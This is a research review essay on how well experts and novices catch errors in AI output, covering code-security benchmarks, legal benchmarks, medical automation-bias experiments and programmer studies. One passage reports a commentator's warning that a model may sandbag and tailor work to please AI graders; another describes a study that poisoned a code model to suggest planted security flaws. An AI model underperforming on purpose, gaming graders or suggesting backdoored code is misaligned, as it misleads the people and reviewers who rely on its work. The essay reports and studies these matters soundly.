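Security flaws in code are useful for comparing model generations because scanning software can count many of them the same way for every model. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) gave four of Anthropic's Claude models 26 requests for Python programs, taken from an existing benchmark and covering nine common weaknesses. These include SQL injection, where an attacker types a database command into a form and the program runs it, and passwords written directly into the code.

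Two scanners, CodeQL and Bandit, checked each program. A second AI model also reviewed it, and the first model then rewrote the code using the review. In one version of the experiment, the first model also received the scanners' findings, and the last column of the table shows the results from that version. Surikov ran every request ten times per model in each version and averaged the results.

| Model | Findings per first draft | First drafts with no findings | Findings after rewriting |
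|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | 54% | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 47% | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.44 | 35% | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 31% | 0.62 |

Sonnet 5's first drafts had 32 percent more findings than those of its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. The table has no other pair of successive models, so it can't establish a trend, but it shows that a newer model can write less secure code. Surikov also cites an earlier report by Wessling, in which 45 percent of AI-written code samples failed security tests and newer or larger models did no better. In Surikov's test, however, the larger Opus 4.8 had the cleanest first drafts, so size may help in some cases.

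Haiku's first drafts had about two and a half times as many findings as Opus's, but after rewriting the two were nearly equal. For known kinds of flaw, scanning and rewriting the code mattered more than which model wrote the first draft. But 15 to 22 percent of rewrites introduced at least one kind of finding that the original code did not have.

These numbers count only the flaws that the scanners can recognise. In the version shown in the table, the same scanners were used to guide the model's fixes and to check the result, so the last column probably makes the code look safer than it is. For example, a program that shows one customer another customer's orders may contain no suspicious pattern, and finding that flaw requires someone who knows what each customer is supposed to see.

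### Weak arguments in legal work

Tests of complete legal work come closer to measuring this kind of error. Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. AI systems produce pieces of legal work, which are each graded against a list of yes-or-no criteria. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) uses an all-pass standard, under which work succeeds only if it meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes a private set of 120 such tasks across 24 areas of law, including mergers, tax and bankruptcy.

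Vals AI (2026), another testing firm, ran the benchmark on tasks that Harvey had kept out of the public set. In its November 2026 results, the best model passed 27 percent of the tasks, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, passed 4 percent. The stronger model produced far more acceptable work, but most of its work still had at least one fault.

A model with a pass rate of 27 percent can still do most of the work correctly. If each task had 30 criteria and a model met each one with a probability of 96 percent, independently of the others, it would meet all 30 on about 29 percent of tasks. The average piece of work would have one or two faults. A reviewer would have to find them among nearly 30 things done properly, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that people are bad at this when they read without a procedure.

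A related test by Harvey of AI-written briefs gives a clearer picture of the faults. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. They also relied on decisions that courts had later set aside. All the cases were real, and the errors could pass for ordinary legal writing.

Some of these faults take more skill to find than others. A citator can flag a decision that a court has set aside. An assistant could find a dropped argument by comparing the brief with the earlier filing, but it takes a lawyer to decide whether the argument was worth keeping. Needless concessions are harder still to find, because the same concession may be a sensible tactic in one case and a serious mistake in another. A lawyer reviewing a new brief has to find these faults without the list of yes-or-no criteria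 that a grader can use.

Harvey has a commercial interest in these results, since buyers who worry about general-purpose models may prefer a specialised product. The runs by Vals AI and Artificial Analysis make it less likely that Harvey got the scores wrong, but Harvey still chose the tasks and the criteria. The results also cover only recent models, so they do not show that older models made fewer mistakes of judgement. An older model that invented a quarter of its citations may well have argued badly too.

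Thomson Reuters (2026), the company behind Westlaw, argues that a score built only on yes-or-no criteria misses some failures that an experienced attorney is much more likely to notice. This supports the view that domain expertise becomes more valuable as obvious errors disappear. But this is an argument for the company's own benchmark, CoCoBench, not a measurement of how often attorneys catch such failures.

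### Missing facts and polished presentation

One comparison between successive models does suggest that the newer one's errors were harder to notice. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's overall index, but 14 points lower on SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, one of the tests in the firm's coding index. The firm says the score fell because the newer model was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers. *Critical or Compliant?* found that omissions were the hardest errors to notice, and someone who upgraded because of the overall score would have gotten more of them. This is only one test of one pair of models, so it can't show that omissions are generally becoming more common.

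The presentation of work can also improve faster than its substance. AA-Briefcase, another test from Artificial Analysis, simulates projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. It rates models on the Elo scale, where the gap between two ratings gives the chance that graders prefer one model's work to the other's. Artificial Analysis reports that Gemini 4 Carbon gained 293 points over Gemini 4 Argon for presentation but only 120 for the quality of its analysis. On the usual version of the scale, graders would prefer Carbon's presentation about 84 percent of the time and its analysis about 67 percent. A client who judged by appearance would overestimate how much the analysis had improved.

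By contrast, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra's analysis improved on the same test while its presentation got worse. Presentation therefore does not reliably improve as models become more capable, and it is a poor guide to whether a new model's work is sound.

GPT-6 Astra's other results were similarly uneven. It gained 6 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, but lost about 80 Elo points on a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations. It also lost 2 to 3 points on several other tests, including one on reasoning over long documents. Someone who has learned where to trust the old model can't assume that the new one is at least as good in those areas. Users have to redo some of their checking with every release, and people with long experience of the tools lose part of their advantage.

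High ability also doesn't guarantee that a model will do what the user wanted. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) says GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is poor at working out what the user is asking for. Mowshowitz also warns of sandbagging (performing below one's ability) and of the model being good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly. If that is right, a second AI model may approve work that isn't what the user wanted. These claims are a commentator's judgement, based partly on other users' reports, and not the result of a controlled test.

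The case for expert checkers is less clear when the mistake is about what the user wanted. A specialist may see that an analysis is technically correct without knowing that it answers the wrong question. The person who asked for it may notice this immediately, even with little domain expertise. Sandbagging is harder for that person to detect, because the work may follow the request but be worse than it could have been, and recognising this requires some idea of what good work would look like.

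### Error rate, number of claims and difficulty per check

Three quantities determine how much checking a document needs. If it contains *n* claims, a share *e* of them is wrong and each takes *κ* minutes to check, then

time for a full check = *n* × *κ*

wrong claims in the document = *n* × *e*

checking time per wrong claim = *κ*/*e*

Suppose an older model writes a memo with 10 claims, of which 5 percent are wrong on average, and each takes 3 minutes to check. A full check takes 30 minutes, and the average memo contains 0.5 errors. A newer model writes 20 claims, of which only 1 percent are wrong, but each takes 4 minutes to check because the claims are less familiar. The average memo now contains 0.2 errors, so it is safer to use unchecked, but a full check takes 80 minutes. Checking therefore takes 400 minutes for every wrong claim in the memos, up from 60. If the checker catches the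 same share of errors as before, each uncaught error would have to do almost seven times as much harm for the full check to be equally worthwhile.

In this example, the workload claim is true for anyone who insists on a full check, even though the newer model makes fewer errors. The skill claim does not follow, because an organisation could handle the longer memos by hiring more people of the same skill or by using software for the lookups. It would need people with more expertise only if time and a good database couldn't overcome the extra difficulty.

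The evidence on difficulty is the most limited of the three. The fame of a cited case and the number of missing facts are indirect signs of how hard an output is to check. None of these tests measured how long people took to check the work of successive models, or compared how often experts and novices caught errors. Benchmark error rates can't replace these measurements, because a model that makes many obvious mistakes may be easier to use safely than one that makes a few hidden ones.

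## Medical experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice

Medical researchers often give clinicians cases with known answers, along with AI advice that is deliberately wrong in some of them. Because everyone faces the same kinds of errors, the researchers can compare how often experts and novices notice them.

These studies usually report how often people reach the right answer despite wrong advice. That figure can be lower than the rate at which they reject the advice, because a doctor may reject it and then make a different mistake. Some doctors would also have got the case wrong without advice, so a study that doesn't measure unaided performance can overstate how many mistakes the AI caused.

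### Radiologists reading mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists at three levels of experience each read 50 mammograms and assigned every one a BI-RADS category. BI-RADS is a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, and it guides the choice between routine screening, early follow-up and biopsy.

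The researchers controlled the category suggested for each image and used no AI system, but the radiologists believed that one was making the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
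| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, experience made almost no difference to accuracy. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms. Out of 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, the average inexperienced radiologist read between two and three correctly, and the average very experienced radiologist read between five and six correctly.

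The inexperienced readers rejected about 20 percent of the AI's correct suggestions, so their difficulty was at least partly in knowing which suggestions to reject. They were also especially likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category. On Dratsch and colleagues' measure of this bias, they averaged 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones. A category that is too high tends to lead to an unnecessary test, whereas one that is too low can lead to a missed cancer.

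### Trainees reading written cases

A smaller experiment found a much sharper difference between beginners and more advanced doctors. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, recruited 20 radiology residents, who are doctors training in the specialty. Ten were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

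The residents read 15 invented cases written by ChatGPT-4 Turbo and reviewed by two radiologists. Each case described the patient and the scan findings in words and gave an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Every case had two versions, one with a sound estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one version.

The early-stage residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or annual screening, in 77.3 percent of cases when the AI's estimates were sound, but in only 45.3 percent when they were wrong. The advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7 to 89.3 percent. When the patient had cancer and the AI gave a falsely low risk, the early-stage residents' accuracy fell from 92 to 48 percent, although each figure comes from only 25 answers.

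Surprisingly, these trainees resisted wrong advice much better than the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study. Differences between the tasks probably explain most of this. The residents could compare the AI's estimate with a written description of the findings, and the wrong estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points. A low risk estimate, for example, would clearly contradict a description of a suspicious lump. Radiologists looking at an image have to find the evidence against the AI themselves. How many errors an expert catches therefore seems to depend heavily on how clearly the evidence contradicts the AI's advice, so a high catch rate on one task does not guarantee a high rate on another.

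### Separating skill from deference

Experienced doctors could do better when the AI's advice is wrong because they read cases better or because they defer to the AI less. The explanation affects whether safe use requires more expert users, since learning to read mammograms takes years, but a hospital might reduce deference quickly by changing how or when doctors see the advice.

Dratsch and colleagues could not separate these explanations because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, they did not compare the results with radiologists working without AI. A simple model gives a rough estimate. Suppose a doctor would get a share *s* of cases right alone, and adopts the AI's answer in a share *q* of cases, regardless of whether it is right. Then

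accuracy with right advice = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *s*

accuracy with wrong advice = (1 − *q*) × *s*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *q*, so the drop in accuracy is the estimate of deference. Substituting *q* into the second line gives the unaided accuracy *s*.

| Doctors | Estimated deference (*q*) | Estimated unaided accuracy (*s*) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 60% | 49% |
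| Moderately experienced radiologists | 57% | 57% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 37% | 72% |
| Early-stage residents | 32% | 67% |
| Advanced residents | 1% | 91% |

If the inexperienced radiologists had deferred as rarely as the very experienced ones but read no better than they did, their accuracy under wrong advice would have risen from about 20 percent to 31 percent. The very experienced radiologists reached 45.5 percent. By this estimate, less deference accounts for a little under half of the gap and better reading for the rest. The split for the residents is similar. These numbers are only a rough guide, because doctors probably defer more on the cases they find hardest and the estimate does not account for this.

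*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine doctors who looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on brain scans both with and without AI. In some cases the AI flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced doctors rated 63.3 percent of those cases as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3 percent with it. The share fell from 60 to 46.7 percent for moderately experienced doctors and stayed at 63.3 percent for very experienced ones.

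The three groups did almost equally well on these cases without AI, so a difference in basic skill can't easily explain why they responded so differently to its advice. This is the best evidence here that experience reduces deference itself. But each group had only three readers, so one unusually stubborn or trusting reader could have changed the result.

### Doctors trained to use AI

The experiments so far compare levels of domain expertise. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested doctors who had also trained in using AI. All 44 doctors in the trial, which took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

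The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the doctors' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

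Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second. Only half of the second group's cases contained an inserted error, so if both groups did equally well on the others, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice the average loss. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 percent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT at all.

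The course did not make doctors immune to wrong advice, but it may still have helped. The trial can't show whether it did because, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion*, there were no untrained doctors for comparison. The trial also did not compare senior and junior doctors, so it provides little evidence on whether domain expertise protects people.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a way to make the errors easier to notice. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case. The light's colour showed the average rating that three language models from different families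 gave the recommendation.

The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). This gain was about half as large as the loss in the first trial, although the doctors and the AI model were different. The result suggests that software can supply some of the skill needed to spot an error.

However, planted errors are a favourable test of one AI checking another. Catalini and colleagues worry that AI models share blind spots, but there is no particular reason to expect other models to miss an error that a researcher wrote. The traffic light might work less well on mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself.

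### An assistant that makes its own mistakes

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) avoided this problem by studying errors an AI system made on its own. Thirteen family doctors in the Madrid region each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, drawn from 40 deliberately difficult cases. In 140 of the 260 consultations, an assistant called Medsys listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, it still produced suggestions, but the doctor did not see them.

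The hidden suggestions show how often doctors make the same mistake as the AI without seeing its advice. The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the error in 29 of these (57 percent). The suggestion was wrong in 47 of the consultations where it was hidden, and the doctor made the same error in 19 of these (40 percent).

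When the AI's advice was wrong, doctors in the assisted consultations made the same mistake more than half of the time, but they would probably have made most of those mistakes anyway. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a reduction of 3 points to an increase of 37, so the advice may have had no effect. The AI's natural errors may overlap with doctors' own errors more than planted ones do, because a case that misleads the AI may also mislead the doctor.

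Overall, the assistant helped doctors, who had the right diagnosis among their top three in an estimated 74.6 percent of consultations with it, compared with 62.3 percent without it. Consultations with the assistant took about 11 percent longer.

The doctors who did worst alone seemed to gain the most, with an estimated benefit of 35 percentage points for the weakest quarter. The strongest quarter had an estimated loss of 3 points, which could easily be chance. Part of this pattern may be an illusion, because Cusacovich and colleagues judged each doctor's ability from the same unassisted consultations they used for the comparison. A good doctor who had an unlucky run would look weak and then seem to improve with AI. One of the study's listed affiliations is the company that makes the assistant. Still, the result is a reminder that people who are worse at catching an AI's errors can benefit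 more from its correct answers.

### Lay users: asking and checking

The participants described so far were all doctors. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 1,298 adults in the UK, who imagined having the symptoms described in a short scenario. They had to choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some used one of three language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or trusted health websites.

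Given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time, which was worse than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. People using the models chose the right course of action less than 44.2 percent of the time, about the same as the control group. The models alone chose correctly in only 56.3 percent of cases, so many people would have chosen wrongly even if they had always followed the models' advice.

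GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7 percent of its conversations with users, Llama 3 in 67 percent and Command R+ in 73.2 percent. The average, about 69 percent, is 26 percentage points below the models' rate when they were given the full scenario. Users named a relevant condition in their final answers even less often, at least 34 points below the rate in the conversations.

Much of the first loss came from users leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later. Doctors learn to ask about details that patients don't know are important, but these users had nobody to ask them. The models also contributed to the loss. When two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words, the model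 told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss looks more like a failure of checking. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were correct. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7 percent of those were correct. Picking suggestions at random would have been right about 34 percent of the time, so users could barely tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. One user explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

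The lay users therefore failed at both, and more of the loss came after the model had given the right answer. Some of that loss may have come from people forgetting a condition or leaving it out of their answer, rather than from poor judgement. The study also had no doctors using the same models, so it doesn't show how much medical training would have helped. The models date from 2024, and a newer one that asked better questions might remove much of the first problem without requiring more expertise from the user.

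Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested more directly how well people can check AI advice. They showed 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians an image and an AI diagnosis, so nobody had to describe symptoms. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, explanations written by a language model raised lay people's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 percent when the AI was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. Medical students fell in between, deferring to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

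The comparison between lay people and physicians is not quite fair, because lay people only decided whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians had the harder job of listing possible skin diseases (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*). But the lead author's account of the difference fits Stein's argument that experts have an independent standard. According to that account, physicians compared the explanation with a diagnosis they already had in mind, whereas lay people used it to form their opinion.

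Lay people can benefit from the AI even if they are bad at catching its errors. If the two figures are changes in percentage points, the gains and losses cancel out when the AI is right about 62 percent of the time. Above that, lay users benefit on average, and more so as the AI improves. Zewe also reports that the people who deferred most were those who did worst without AI. Some of that deference was probably sensible, since a person who knows little about moles may do best to trust a system that is usually right. The danger is greatest for someone who has an unusual case that the AI gets wrong and no way of knowing that it is wrong.

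### Noticing an error and acting on it

In the breast-imaging experiment, mild doubt was apparently not enough to make beginners overrule the AI. The early-stage residents' median confidence in the AI's estimate was 4 out of 5 when it was sound and 3 when it was wrong, yet they chose the wrong next step in more than half of the cases with wrong estimates. The advanced residents' confidence fell further, from 5 to 1.

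An experiment in education measured separately whether people noticed an AI's errors and whether they acted on them. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The participants first rated the videos on their own, then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, marked how far they agreed with each, and could change their own ratings. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points away on a five-point scale. They discarded planted errors that were not clearly wrong or that needed outside knowledge to recognise, which left 26.

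The experts disagreed with the planted errors 44 percent of the time and with sound scores 10 percent. They caught 29 percent of the errors that were two points off, 41 percent of those three points off and 55 percent of those four points off. Catching fewer than half is unimpressive, because the errors were large, the experts could check them by watching the video, and they had been told to verify the AI's scores.

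However, experts who failed to object to an error usually did not copy it. They changed their own rating in only 21 percent of the instances with a planted error and 17 percent of those with a sound score. Keeping their ratings often protected them from bad advice, even when they hadn't noticed anything wrong, but it also meant that they ignored much of the good advice. Measuring only agreement would have made the experts look more vulnerable than they were.

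The order of the steps may explain this. The experts gave their own rating before they saw the AI's, whereas the radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw its suggestion while deciding. Columbia DBMI reports a similar effect in the skin study, where even physicians deferred more if they saw the AI's answer first. Asking people to answer before they see the advice might prevent some escaped errors without making anyone more expert. It would also lose much of the time that AI saves, because people would still have to do the task themselves.

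The teaching experiment also shows how narrow expertise can be. In a video about cell division, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 teaching experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. Catching the error required knowledge of biology, and one expert commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge the explanation.

### Errors as rare as those in practice

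In the mammogram experiment, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, which Sánchez describes as far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. At that rate, the very experienced readers would overcome about 77 more errors per 1,000 mammograms than the inexperienced readers. If only 1 percent of suggestions were wrong and the readers' accuracy stayed the same, they would overcome between two and three more per 1,000.

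Radiologists' accuracy might change if wrong AI advice were rarer. Radiologists who keep seeing odd suggestions have a reason to become suspicious, which they would lack if only one suggestion in a hundred were odd, and the low-prevalence effect would make a rare error easier to miss. The experiment may therefore overstate the number of errors that go unnoticed in a working clinic but understate the proportion. However, real consequences could make radiologists more careful in a clinic, since nobody in these experiments could harm a patient by being careless.

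Deference also seems to rise when advice is harder to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical education, cites research with this result. If the errors of stronger systems are harder to verify, doctors might catch a smaller share of them, both because the errors are less visible and because the doctors trust the system more. But none of these experiments used the same doctors and cases to compare errors that weaker and stronger systems made on their own. The two trials by Qazi and colleagues used different generations of ChatGPT, but the researchers wrote the errors in both.

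Most of the samples are also small, so the exact differences between experience groups are unreliable. The general finding that wrong advice misleads clinicians is better supported. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which biased AI advice with explanations lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

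Most of the planted errors in these studies are wrong statements, which give a checker something to disagree with, but an AI system can also overlook something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. The readers' median detection rate for cancers that the AI failed to flag was 71 percent when they worked alone and 39 percent when they used the AI. Because these readers could find most of the cancers unaided, many of the additional misses came from how they searched with the AI rather than from a lack of skill.

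## Experiments with programmers using and reviewing AI code

A programmer can run AI-written code and see whether it works, which a doctor can't do with a diagnosis. Researchers who study programmers have therefore focused on errors that remain even when the code works, especially security flaws.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) ran one of the first such experiments. They gave 47 people, most of them students, up to two hours for a set of short programming tasks, and analysed five of the tasks. Thirty-three participants could use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, and the other 14 could not. Everyone could search the web.

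| Task | Secure solutions with the assistant | Secure solutions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Convert a number to text in C | 21% | 14% |

Participants with the assistant did worse than those without it on four of the five tasks, but on average they rated their answers as more secure on all five. The assistant gave one participant message-signing code that would not run. The error message showed that a library was missing, so the participant added it, wrote some tests and submitted the code when it passed. The tests showed that the program could sign a message, but not that the signature was secure.

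Security training seemed to help. Across all five tasks, having the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, and so did never having taken a security class. Both results were borderline statistically significant. People with security experience also copied less of the assistant's output on the encryption task (9 percent, compared with 22 percent for the others) and the database task (7 percent, compared with 25 percent), but not on the signing task. People with security training may write safer code themselves, so these results don't show that they caught more of the assistant's errors.

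### Newer assistants

The disadvantage disappeared in a larger experiment with Google's Gemini. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers, most of them freelancers, to build part of a website where users log in and save links. A third worked without AI, a third used the free version of Gemini and a third used the paid version. All were told to pay attention to security.

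The researchers checked each working program for five kinds of flaw and gave a point for each one it avoided. The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, but the differences could be due to chance. Jost and colleagues also cite a smaller study by Asare and colleagues, in which people using GitHub Copilot wrote more secure code than others on the harder problem and did about as well on the easier one. The tasks and participants differed from those in Perry's experiment, so better models may not be the only reason the results changed.

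Gemini helped most with well-known problems. Insecure password storage appeared in 40 percent of programs written without AI and 19 percent of those written with it. But about 95 percent of programs in each group were vulnerable to cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend. Only four participants reported doing anything to prevent it.

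Developers with more years of programming wrote more secure code. About five extra years raised the odds of avoiding a flaw by 43 percent according to the paper's text, or 23 percent according to its table of results. Security experience didn't have this effect. Developers with it scored 1.95 on average, compared with 2.20 for those without it, although having taken a course could count as experience. The estimates combine people who used AI with people who didn't, so they don't show whether experienced programmers were better at catching Gemini's mistakes.

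In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed professional developers about security and then watched 14 of them work with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a task that did not mention security. None of the 14 brought it up in their first prompt, even though they had just been discussing it, and only two caught a flaw that the task hadn't pointed out.

One of the two was adding a feature that lets users update their profiles. She saw that the AI's code took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could change somebody else's profile. The other relied more on the habit of asking than on what he already knew. When he asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, it raised a type of attack that he admitted he hadn't thought of.

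Security knowledge may encourage programmers to use AI to check their code. In *Exploring the Role of Security Experience and ChatGPT Usage Strategies* (2026), people with high and lower security expertise used ChatGPT in broadly similar ways, but those with high expertise more often used it to check whether their code was secure.

Bappy and colleagues found that experience did not predict who caught the flaws. The two participants who caught them had two and three years of experience. But nobody in the sample had more than five years, so the study can't show how a developer with 15 years would have done.

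### Planted flaws

Few experiments have run the most direct test of the skill claim, which is to plant bugs in AI-written code and compare how many junior and senior programmers catch. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) comes closest, with a laboratory study of 30 professional developers, 12 of whom worked mainly in cybersecurity.

The developers wrote three short programs. Ten used a tool that generated code from a description, ten used one that completed code as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. The researchers had trained the model behind both tools to suggest code with four security flaws: a fixed encryption key, a weak encryption mode, an opening for SQL injection, and an opening for command injection, in which an attacker gets the server to run their own commands. The table shows how many of the planted flaws ended up in the developers' code, added up from the individual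 results.

| Tool | Security experts | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Generates code from a description | 11 of 16 (69%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
| Completes code as the user types | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |

The second row is a poor measure of who notices errors, though it seems to count against expertise. Many developers with the completion tool copied examples from the web, and pasting in a whole example kept the tool from making a suggestion. The non-experts relied on these examples and often ended up with secure code without knowing why it was secure.

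The first row is a better test, and the experts in it did somewhat better. But there were only four of them, and two accepted every planted flaw. A third rejected most of the suggestions because he wasn't sure the tool was reliable, and he worried mainly about whether the code would work. Only one clearly set out to fix the security problems. In the study as a whole, years of programming experience made no significant difference.

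When the researchers asked them afterwards, most of the experts knew about the security issues. They said they had concentrated on getting the programs to work in the time available. Like Renfer, the government lawyer in *Fivehouse*, they had relevant knowledge but did not apply it. They might take more care with their own company's product than with an exercise that paid $12.

Comparison with the ten developers who had no AI tool shows which flaws the AI caused. Nine of the ten left their code open to SQL injection, the same number as in the group that generated code from a description. But only one of the nine who completed the encryption task without AI chose a weak encryption mode, compared with eight of the ten who generated code. Planted flaws do the most damage when developers would otherwise have found a safe example.

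Security reminders may help programmers more than seniority does. Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment in which Serafini and colleagues altered ChatGPT's answers to include insecure code. Developers often trusted the suggestions, but they used less of the insecure code when given security prompts and guidelines.

### Reviewing code with an AI label

In the experiments so far, programmers wrote code with an AI assistant. Many companies also have a second person review code before it goes into a product, and that person can catch what the author missed. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers behave differently when they believe an AI wrote the code.

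The researchers recruited 32 software practitioners with an average of seven years in the industry. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines while a device tracked their eye movements. People had written all of the code before ChatGPT and Copilot came out, but some sections were labeled as AI-generated and shown with the supposed prompt. The labeled sections varied between participants, so the researchers could compare how people read the same lines with and without a label.

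Reviewers looked at labelled code for longer. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60 percent, on a complex 25-line section but made almost no difference on very short ones. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which suggests whether someone is reading line by line (short jumps) or skimming (long jumps), did not change. Khojah and colleagues therefore conclude that the reviewers spent more time without reading more thoroughly.

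That conclusion may be too pessimistic about the extra time. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who looked at buggy code for longer found more bugs. The files in their own experiment contained planted faults, but the researchers did not measure who found them or compare reviewers by experience. The experiment therefore shows that an AI label slows review, but not whether reviewers do a better job as a result.

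Reviewers may pay more attention to who submitted the code than to whether AI helped write it. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) found that disclosing AI use had no effect on reviewers' judgements, but that they rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they thought a junior developer had submitted it. Senior and junior reviewers did not differ significantly in this bias. If this pattern holds in practice, reviewers may judge AI-written code more favourably when a senior engineer submits it, even if that engineer hardly checked it. However, the author's seniority did not affect how many comments reviewers made, so they may have looked equally hard for problems in both cases.

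### Errors that pass the tests

One developer in the eye-tracking experiment thought that automated tests would catch many human mistakes, but that AI-generated code "might pass those but still be logically wrong". A test compares a program's result on a chosen input with the right answer, and even a beginner can see from a failure that something is wrong.

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra et al., 2026) shows how useful that signal can be. In the study, 917 students in an introductory course used GPT-4o-mini to write short programs in C. When the model's code was correct, the researchers' software usually replaced it with a version containing a small bug. The students knew the model was likely to make mistakes, and hidden tests showed them when the code failed. They succeeded on their next attempt more often after a planted bug than after a failure caused by their own prompt.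 Because the tests had already detected the bugs, the study shows how well beginners can repair errors but not whether they would notice them.

Tests give programmers a limited check on AI code that clinicians rarely have for AI advice, so an expert programmer's review matters mostly for errors the tests don't cover.

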